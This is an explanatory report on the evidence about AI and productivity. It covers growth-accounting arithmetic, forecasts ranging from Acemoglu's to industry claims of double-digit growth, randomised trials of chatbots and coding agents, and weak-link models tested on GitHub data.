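# Will AI deliver broad economic gains? The evidence on productivity

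## What is predicted, and what productivity means

Productivity is the amount that a worker, a firm or a country produces with a given quantity of inputs, such as hours of work and machinery. Its growth limits how fast living standards can rise in the long run, because people can have more without working longer only if each hour of work produces more. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, banks, economists and AI companies have published predictions of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to productivity. Most of these concern generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and other content on request. The predictions range from a gain that would be hard to detect in official statistics to whole economies doubling in size within a year.

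### Output, hours and capital

Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Both are hard to measure. Sytsma (2025) points out in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* that statisticians can count cars more easily than the output of a hospital or a law firm, and that a chatbot people use for free adds little to GDP however much they value it.

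Output per hour of work can rise because of capital deepening, which is an increase in the amount of capital (machines, buildings, software) per hour worked. It can also rise because the economy gets more out of the labour and capital it already has. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs combined, captures this second kind of gain. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they estimate how much output growth the extra labour and capital account for and treat the remainder as TFP growth.

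The usual way to separate the two starts from a simple description of production, Y = A × K^α × H^(1−α). Y is output, K is capital, H is hours worked, A is TFP, and α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Dividing both sides by H gives Y/H = A × (K/H)^α. For small changes, this becomes the growth-accounting identity:

growth of output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour) + TFP growth

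Suppose capital's share is one third, capital per hour grows by 3% a year and output per hour by 2%. Capital deepening then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth (one third of 3), and TFP for the other 1. Now suppose firms build data centres so quickly that capital per hour grows by 6%, while their methods improve no faster than before. Capital deepening contributes 2 points, TFP still contributes 1, and labour productivity growth rises from 2% to 3%. The extra point lasts only as long as capital per hour keeps growing by 6%. Because capital is growing faster than output, firms must invest an ever larger share of output to sustain that pace.

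This matters for AI because the technology arrived together with an investment boom. Sytsma's breakdown of US figures has the contribution of capital deepening rising from about 0.3 points a year in the 2010s to 0.9 points since 2023, with only a modest improvement in TFP. (Sytsma also counts the quality of labour, meaning the skills and experience of the workforce, as a separate component. The simpler identity above leaves it inside TFP.)

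Output per hour can rise without total output rising. If AI lets a firm do 100 hours of work in 80, its labour productivity rises by 25%. Total output rises only if workers use the other 20 hours to produce something, at that firm or elsewhere. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) warns that the gains could weaken if displaced workers are slow to find new tasks or end up in less productive ones.

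### Levels, growth rates and the size of the predictions

Much confusion about AI forecasts comes from mixing up changes in the level of productivity with changes in its growth rate. A change in level is a one-time rise of so many per cent, while a change in growth rate is measured in percentage points per year and compounds. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, gives an example in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation. US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and by about 2.2% a year from mid-2022. If that difference of 0.7 points lasted for a decade, it would leave GDP per person 7% higher than otherwise.

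The best-known optimistic forecast comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), estimated that generative AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth "by just under 1½pp [percentage points] over a 10-year period following widespread adoption". An extra 1.5 points a year would double the growth rate of the 2010s and, after ten years, leave output per hour about 16% higher than it would otherwise be. The ten years begin whenever adoption becomes widespread, so the forecast has no fixed start date.

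The bank's public summary, Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, is easier to misread. It says AI tools could lift productivity growth "by 1.5 percentage points over a 10-year period" but omits the word "annual", so a reader could take 1.5 points for the total. A later Goldman Sachs article, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, makes clear that the figure is annual and adds a smaller one, 0.7 to 1.3 points, for most emerging economies, where more people work in farming and construction. The 7% in the earlier title is a change in the level of world output, not its growth rate.

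Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. That is about 0.07 points a year, less than a twentieth of the Goldman Sachs figure, though the Goldman Sachs figure is for labour productivity rather than TFP. The identity allows a rough conversion. If capital per hour eventually grows in step with output per hour, a TFP gain of 0.66% becomes a labour productivity gain of 0.66 ÷ (1 − ⅓), or about 1%. After a decade, for every $100 Americans would otherwise have produced, they would produce about $101 under Acemoglu's forecast and $116 under Goldman Sachs's. Sytsma cites a range of 0.1 to 1.5 points a year through 2040, which covers nearly all of the gap between the two forecasts.

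Some people in the AI industry expect far more. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a trade-press brief, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested AI could push economic growth to 10 or 15% a year, and that Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which the brief interprets as growth of 100% a year. These figures are growth rates for total output, while the Goldman Sachs figure is an addition to productivity growth. Syverson puts the boost from earlier general-purpose technologies at 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two, and notes that no whole economy has yet seen the productivity gains of 5 to 10% a year that some AI boosters claim.

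| Prediction or record | What grows | Rate | Effect after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | up to 0.07 points a year extra | up to 0.66% higher |
| Earlier technologies (Syverson) | Labour productivity | 1 to 1.5 points a year extra | 10 to 16% higher |
| Hatzius and colleagues | US labour productivity | just under 1.5 points a year extra | about 16% higher |
| Amodei | Output | 10 to 15% a year in all | 2.6 to 4 times as large |
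| Aschenbrenner | Output | 30% a year or more in all | about 14 times as large, or more |

The highest and lowest predictions in this table differ partly because they assume different kinds of change from AI. If AI only makes existing tasks cheaper, it raises the level of productivity. Growth speeds up while the change spreads through the economy, then falls back to its old pace. If AI also speeds up invention, the growth rate could stay higher. The National Academies consider this possibility more important in the long run because even small differences in growth compound. Lasting double-digit growth would need this second kind of change.

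### Two arguments for large gains

Most of the case for gains on the scale of the Goldman Sachs forecast rests on one of two arguments. The first starts from individual tasks and adds up the savings. It needs four premises:

1. AI raises output per hour on many tasks.
2. Those gains reach the output of the firms where people do the tasks.
3. Firms across the economy use AI in this way.
4. The gains exceed the cost of getting them.

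Each premise can fail while the ones before it hold. Suppose a lawyer drafts a contract with AI in one hour instead of four. If the other side still needs three weeks to negotiate, the firm may complete no more contracts than before, and the second premise fails. If the firm completes more contracts but only a few large firms work this way, national productivity will hardly rise. And if the firm spends the three saved hours checking the draft, or spends what those hours are worth on software and retraining, there is little net gain.

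Forecasters often begin with task exposure, a judgement that AI could do a task or markedly speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Hatzius and colleagues judged that AI could automate about a quarter of current work tasks in the US, and based their growth estimate on the labour this would save. Exposure is rather indirect evidence for the first premise and leaves the other three open.

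The second argument compares AI with earlier technologies. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples. The National Academies conclude that AI meets all three conditions, and Syverson calls it plausibly the newest general-purpose technology. Such technologies have brought large gains after a delay. According to Sytsma, electric motors reached US factories in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. If AI is one of these technologies, large gains should follow once firms have reorganised around it.

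Weak results today count against the task argument, at least as a description of the present, but anyone who relies on the historical comparison expects weak results at first. That makes the comparison hard to refute in the short run, which is a reason for caution about it. There are also only a handful of precedents, and economists chose them knowing how they turned out. Still, the comparison draws attention to the possibility that the largest gains will come from ways of working that do not exist yet, which a sum of task savings leaves out.

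### What AI could do by late 2026

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems could carry out long stretches of computer work with little help. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5.2*, its page for the model it released in November 2026, that the system can run loosely specified engineering projects for days and direct more than a thousand subordinate AI agents. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, though it still fell well behind in some areas.

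The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of ability on 240 paid freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project comes with the original brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as automated if most of them find the AI's version at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

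In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, matched paid professionals on 2.5% of projects. Those were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8% in mid-2026, for Claude Fable 5. Part of that rise came from a stronger set-up, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project and had a second AI criticise their drafts. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

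A high score on the index does not by itself show a gain in productivity, partly because the projects cover only some kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves physical labour, dealing with clients or being part of a team. These are large parts of most jobs, and Mollick notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

Failed attempts also cost money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If the model had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average of $633 for the human professionals. That is an upper limit, because the Center set the allowance high enough that most projects would not use it all. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same allowance would put the limit at about $360 per accepted project, so the cost comparison is shifting quickly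 in AI's favour. Checking the work also still required people in mid-2026. When the Center tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas human evaluators had passed 6.3%.

The research organisation Epoch AI had the same difficulty with its own office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards that apply to employees. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average. A person had to find and fix faults before any of the work could be used, which takes up some of the time saved. In November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six newer models, and none reached the employee standard. Epoch is one small organisation with demanding standards, so the exact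 figure will not apply to other workplaces. But one result suggests that capability turns into productivity when a model can do a task acceptably at the first attempt most of the time. Hong and colleagues had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because a model could now do this, and Epoch has since partly automated that step in its daily work.

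## Gains on single tasks: what the experiments measured

The task argument for large gains begins with the premise that AI raises output per hour on many tasks. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index measure what AI systems can do alone, but most people who use AI use it as an aid, and these tests don't measure whether it helps them get more done. Since 2022 researchers have studied this by giving AI tools to some workers and not to others. Most of these experiments found gains, several of them large. But in one, experienced programmers took longer with AI, even though they believed it had made them faster.

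### What an experiment can show

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which workers get the AI tool. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in output too large to be luck must come from the tool. Comparing workers who already use AI with workers who don't is not enough, because the users may be more skilled or more motivated, or have work that suits the tool.

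Sometimes a company gives a tool to one team at a time, which economists call a staggered rollout. Researchers can then compare workers who already have the tool with those still waiting for it. This works like a randomised trial if the company sets the order at random. If managers choose the order, researchers have to assume that output in both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool.

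Researchers must also decide how to measure output. They can record how long a task takes, how many items a worker finishes, or what grade an expert gives the result. But faster work may be worse, workers can finish more items by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and a better grade can't be converted into output per hour. A percentage cut in time is also smaller than the percentage gain in output per hour that it allows. If a task takes 40% less time, a worker can do 67% more of these tasks in an hour (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67).

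### Writing, customer support and consulting

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals through an online survey platform, including marketers, grant writers, managers and data analysts. Each participant did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes that resembled their normal work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Professionals from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used AI.

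On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, a saving of about 40%. Grades rose by 0.45 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average writer ahead of two thirds of the control group. Some people in the control group also used ChatGPT, and a fifth of the ChatGPT group did not, so the effect of using it was probably larger than these differences.

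Most participants pasted in ChatGPT's answer with little or no editing. A third submitted its first answer unchanged. Those who edited spent an average of 3.3 minutes doing so, and their texts scored no better than raw ChatGPT output. Participants could work this way because the tasks called for clear, generic writing, fitted into a short prompt, and needed neither exact facts nor inside knowledge of a company. Noy and Zhang therefore expected smaller gains in real jobs. When they surveyed the participants two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use to them, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

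*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company as the company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The economist Alex Imas, in the review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reports that the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14 to 15%. Less experienced workers gained 30 to 35%, while the most skilled gained very little, and in some cases the quality of their work slipped slightly. Customer satisfaction held steady overall, according to Fruits and Stout (2026), in the review *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning, since workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before its introduction. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) treats this finding as an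 exception in the literature.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, looked for the limits of such gains. They first circulated the study in 2023 and tested the GPT-4 of that time. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, one group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, worked 25.1% faster, and produced results that graders rated about 40% higher.

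The researchers also gave the consultants a business case that they chose because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Solving it meant combining figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. According to the online summary *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of those working alone reached the correct answer, compared with 60% and 71% in the two AI groups, an average drop of 19 percentage points. The consultants using AI had relied too heavily on its plausible but wrong answers. Because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 was likely to fail, the result doesn't measure how often AI makes skilled people worse at their jobs, but it shows that this can happen, even in their own field. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI does well "jagged" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides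 of it.

### Programmers in the laboratory and at work

More experiments concern programming than any other kind of skilled work, partly because programmers' tools record what they do. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which programmers were asked to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, finished 55.8% faster than those without it.

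The gain was much smaller when programmers used the same tool, Copilot, in their jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials that companies ran between September 2022 and December 2023. The participants were 1,746 programmers at Microsoft, 320 at the consultancy Accenture and 3,054 at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Programmers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for colleagues to review) per week, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of roughly 6 to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero.

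The 26% gain applies to people who took up Copilot because their company offered it. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft programmers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and 30 to 40% of programmers across the three companies never tried it. In the early months, output rose by an average of 4.7% among everyone offered Copilot at Microsoft and Accenture, whether or not they used it, which is too little to distinguish from chance. A manager who bought licences for the whole staff would at first have seen a gain closer to 4.7%.

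Cui and colleagues also report a trial they excluded from the main estimate because layoffs at Accenture affected 42% of the participants. The trial's result was negative but too imprecise to be very informative, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved slightly more of the code after programmers adopted Copilot, while at Accenture the share of code that compiled successfully fell by 17%.

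### Slower while feeling faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a stricter measure, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They listed tasks their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Because they had defined the tasks before the flip, they couldn't look more productive by splitting work up or writing longer code. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

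Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%, which was about 40 percentage points away from the measured effect. Outsiders' forecasts were even less accurate. Economists who read a description of the trial predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

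Nobody had to use AI, so programmers who knew it would slow them down could have ignored it. Becker and colleagues consider over-optimism one likely cause of the slowdown. Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. They lost more time on tasks they knew well. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions that the programmers knew but the AI did not.

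Sixteen people is a small sample, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial may also have missed some of the tasks where AI helps most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to complete without AI.

### Trials of agents

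In 2022, Copilot completed lines of code. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can search a whole project, edit files, run the program and correct their own errors. Results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early Copilot therefore describe an earlier generation of tools. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the standard productivity studies all tested code-completion or chat tools. Participants in METR's 2025 trial had access to an early agent in Cursor, but the models behind it were much weaker than those that followed.

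METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents were spreading quickly among programmers. METR (2026) reported in February that the trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the newcomers.

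METR considers these figures unreliable, for reasons that also matter for similar trials. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people too. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Because the missing people and tasks are mainly those for which AI helps most, METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates.

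It is hard to say how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, puts the average speedup at 6%, with a range of 5 to 25% depending on the task and the programmer. For METR's analysis of agent transcripts (2026), a researcher used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven colleagues would have taken without AI. Comparing those estimates with the time the colleagues actually spent implied that AI had made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. The researcher calls this a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. METR concluded in its February 2026 progress report that newer models speed programmers up materially. That seems right, but no trial has yet established how large the speedup is.

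### Who gains, and on which tasks

In most experiments, the weakest or least experienced workers gained most. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT helped people who wrote poorly on the first task catch up, while strong writers kept their grades and saved time. Among the consultants, quality rose by about 43% for those who had started in the lower half and 17% for those in the upper half. Copilot raised output by 27 to 39% among recent hires at Microsoft and by 8 to 13% among longer-serving staff, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

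These comparisons are all between people in similar jobs, where hiring has already removed much of the variation in skill. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested a wider range of people. In late 2025 they gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve. Participants received an email from a fictional boss, worked through several sources of information and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without the assistant, people who had completed more than half of a degree scored 0.55 standard deviations above those with less education, and the assistant cut this gap to 0.14. Scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.83 for the more educated, so the less educated with AI did better than the more educated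 without it. The trial did not measure output per hour, and the problem required no knowledge of a particular firm.

There are exceptions to this pattern. Imas describes a trial at Google in which AI cut the time per task by 21% and experienced programmers gained more, perhaps because they were better at judging its output. In another trial, small-business owners in Kenya received an AI adviser. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did 8 to 10% worse. Advice on running a business is open-ended, and it can take skill to recognise which parts are good.

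A simple calculation accounts for much of this. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. Prompting the AI, waiting and checking the answer take c minutes, and the answer is usable with probability q. If it is not usable, the worker does the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is

c + (1 − q) × T

which is less than T only if c is smaller than q × T. For a task that takes two hours by hand and an AI that succeeds half the time, prompting, waiting and checking must take less than an hour. An expert who could do the same task in 40 minutes has only 20 minutes for them. This is one reason why METR's programmers could lose time on work they knew well while a newcomer to the same code might have gained.

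The formula also shows why the ease of checking matters. Even an unreliable tool is worth trying if a worker can test its answer in seconds. When checking means redoing the analysis, as in the consultants' business case, the worker either loses the time saved or skips the check and risks a wrong answer. Programmers who use agents regularly seem to have adapted to this. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a study based on a survey and observation, experienced programmers planned the work themselves, checked everything the agents produced, and found them suitable for simple, well-described tasks but not for complex ones. Better models raise q, so more tasks become worth handing over.

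The calculation leaves out learning, on which the evidence is mixed. After their main task, Cruces and colleagues had everyone answer questions without AI, and people who had used it for the task did no worse than the rest. Imas cites a less favourable trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in which 52 software engineers worked with a programming library that was new to them. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. If people learn less on the job because AI does the work, a short trial will overstate the lasting gain.

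### How far the results carry

Fruits and Stout summarise the literature as showing that AI cuts the time tasks take by 15% to more than 50%. That is a fair description of the positive results, but it combines different measures. For example, the 15% for customer support is a rise in issues resolved per hour, which corresponds to a 13% cut in time. The table below converts the main results to output per hour. It gives a range for the consultants because "25.1% faster" could mean a 25.1% rise in speed or a 25.1% cut in time.

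| Experiment | Tasks | Result with AI | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | set by researchers | 55.8% less time | +126% |
| Noy and Zhang | set by researchers | 40% less time | +67% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tasks that suited AI | set by researchers | 25.1% faster | +25 to 34% |
| Cui and colleagues | own work | 26% more pull requests a week | +26%, if hours did not change |
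| METR follow-up, returning programmers | own work | 18% less time (uncertain) | +22% |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | own work | 14 to 15% more issues an hour | +14 to 15% |
| METR follow-up, new programmers | own work | 4% less time (uncertain) | +4% |
| Becker and colleagues | own work | 19% more time | −16% |

The two largest gains come from tasks that researchers assigned. Such tasks have to be short, self-contained and easy to grade, which also makes them easy for AI. Becker and colleagues point out that the web server in Peng and colleagues' experiment was very basic, and that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. In a normal job, people also spend time on work that the tool does not affect, which Cui and colleagues give as one reason their estimate is lower. Task selection can also lower an estimate, as it probably did in METR's second trial. But a forecaster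 who applies the figure from an assigned writing task to all office work will almost certainly overestimate the gain.

The trials also concentrate on text and code. One exception in Imas's review is a Swedish trial of specialised AI for breast-cancer screening, which included more than 100,000 women. Radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer scan readings, and screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without AI. Most other work outside the office has not been studied in a comparable trial.

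Surveys are cheaper than trials and cover more kinds of work, but they depend on people's impressions of how much time AI saves them. METR's 2025 trial is a strong reason to doubt these impressions. The trial also relied on programmers to report their hours, but people can report how long a task took much more easily than they can estimate how long it would have taken without AI. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. One explanation is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week and count this as a huge saving, although nobody needed the display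 very much.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. Some programmers in the 2025 trial said that working with AI took less effort, which may explain why people feel faster when they are not and why they want to keep using AI.

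Experimental results also go out of date as models improve. Companies ran the Copilot trials in 2022 and 2023, and the final version of the consultants' study appeared in March 2026, about three years after GPT-4. Fruits and Stout describe an experiment by Ali Merali that tested the effect of better models directly, by having 300 professional translators work with AI models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time per task by a further 12.3% and improved quality. Figures from 2023 therefore probably understate how much time current tools can save on the same tasks, and METR's 19% slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Newer trials will not easily show how much current tools help, because the programmers who rely most on AI are the least willing to work without it for comparison.

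## Weak links: why faster tasks add less to final output

The experiments measured gains on single tasks, but most products require many tasks, and a firm has to complete all of them. This is one general reason to doubt the second premise of the task argument, that gains on tasks raise a firm's output. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory that makes electric motors, where a robot took over inserting and soldering the motor cables. That stage could then handle 81 to 99% more motors in the same time. But it had taken only about 320 of the 3,197 seconds needed to make a motor, so the estimated gain in total production was about 5%. Even if the stage had taken no time, the gain would have been only 11%.

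Economists call a stage of production a weak link if a new technology does not speed it up and it limits total output. Weak links matter less when more of one stage can make up for less of another.

### From O-rings to a formula

The idea goes back to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on the O-ring theory of economic development. O-rings are the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and failed, destroying the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The accident partly inspired the model, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In Kremer's model, as *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) describes it, a firm's output is its workers' outputs multiplied together. Suppose a product takes ten steps and each worker preserves 95% of its possible value. The result is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the maximum. A machine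 that does one step perfectly raises this to 63%, a gain of about 5%.

The gain is small here because no step can go better than perfectly. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, used a more general formula in 2011 to study why some countries are so much poorer than others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply it to AI. The formula contains an elasticity of substitution, σ, a number for how easily one input can replace another. For two equally weighted stages it is

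Y = [½ × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

X₁ and X₂ are the outputs of the two stages and Y is final output, all relative to their starting levels. When σ is below 1, final output requires both stages.

Suppose the first stage is writing code, which AI speeds up, and the second is checking and releasing it, which stays at its starting level of 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −3. If AI doubles the output of the first stage, final output becomes (½ × 2⁻³ + ½)^(−⅓) = 0.5625^(−⅓) = 1.21, a rise of 21%. A tenfold increase gives 0.5005^(−⅓), a rise of 26%. As the first stage grows further, its term shrinks towards zero and final output approaches 0.5^(−⅓), or about 1.26, so writing more code can't raise final output by more than 26%. Most of that gain comes from the first doubling.

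With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of X₁ × X₂. A tenfold increase in the first stage then more than triples final output, and further increases can raise it without limit.

| Elasticity of substitution | First stage doubles | First stage rises tenfold | First stage rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +21% | +26% | +26% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +82% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +39% | +155% | +700% |
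| 1 | +41% | +216% | no limit |

The elasticity has a modest effect on the gain in final output if AI only doubles a stage's output, but determines that gain almost entirely if AI raises the stage's output tenfold or more. Forecasts of enormous gains therefore depend on the elasticity much more than moderate forecasts do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the weight economists give to weak links.

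Computers are the usual example of a weak-link technology. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer user has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### Writing code and releasing software

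Software is a good place to look for weak links because programmers' tools record several stages of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub Copilot and when.

The study compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that take on a whole task and return a pull request. The autocomplete users subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. The agent users started in 2025 with Claude Code, Codex or Copilot's agents.

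Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study, which compares people's output before and after an event (here, first using a tool) with that of similar people who did not experience it. They paired each adopter with a developer who had made a similar number of commits (sets of related code changes recorded together) over the preceding 11 weeks. Because some apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately, they took the matched developer's output from exactly one year earlier. They measured each person's output relative to that person's own earlier average, and based the main results on weeks 21 to 30, after an initial burst of experimentation had passed.

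Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and releases, the numbered versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by 30%.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
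| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

The last column adds up effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated separately on people who adopted tools in different years, not on one group followed through all three generations. The groups also differed in how active they were before adoption, with autocomplete users making about 18 commits a week and agent users about 6. With every type of tool, the least active developers gained most. For interactive agents, commits rose 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active. The effect on releases also varied by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to roughly zero for Codex and for Copilot's interactive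 agent.

People also often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work anyway, which makes any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched adopters only with developers who were also active on the corresponding date. They also checked that the two groups' output had moved in parallel before adoption. Their estimate of 36% for autocomplete is not far from the 26% that Cui and colleagues found in randomised trials of the same tool.

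As a check, they also applied the method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid account with extra features, had no clear lasting effect on commits. Commits showed a lasting rise of 23% after people started using Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. They argue that even if that whole rise reflected busy periods rather than the tool, interactive agents would still have raised commits by 86% (109 − 23).

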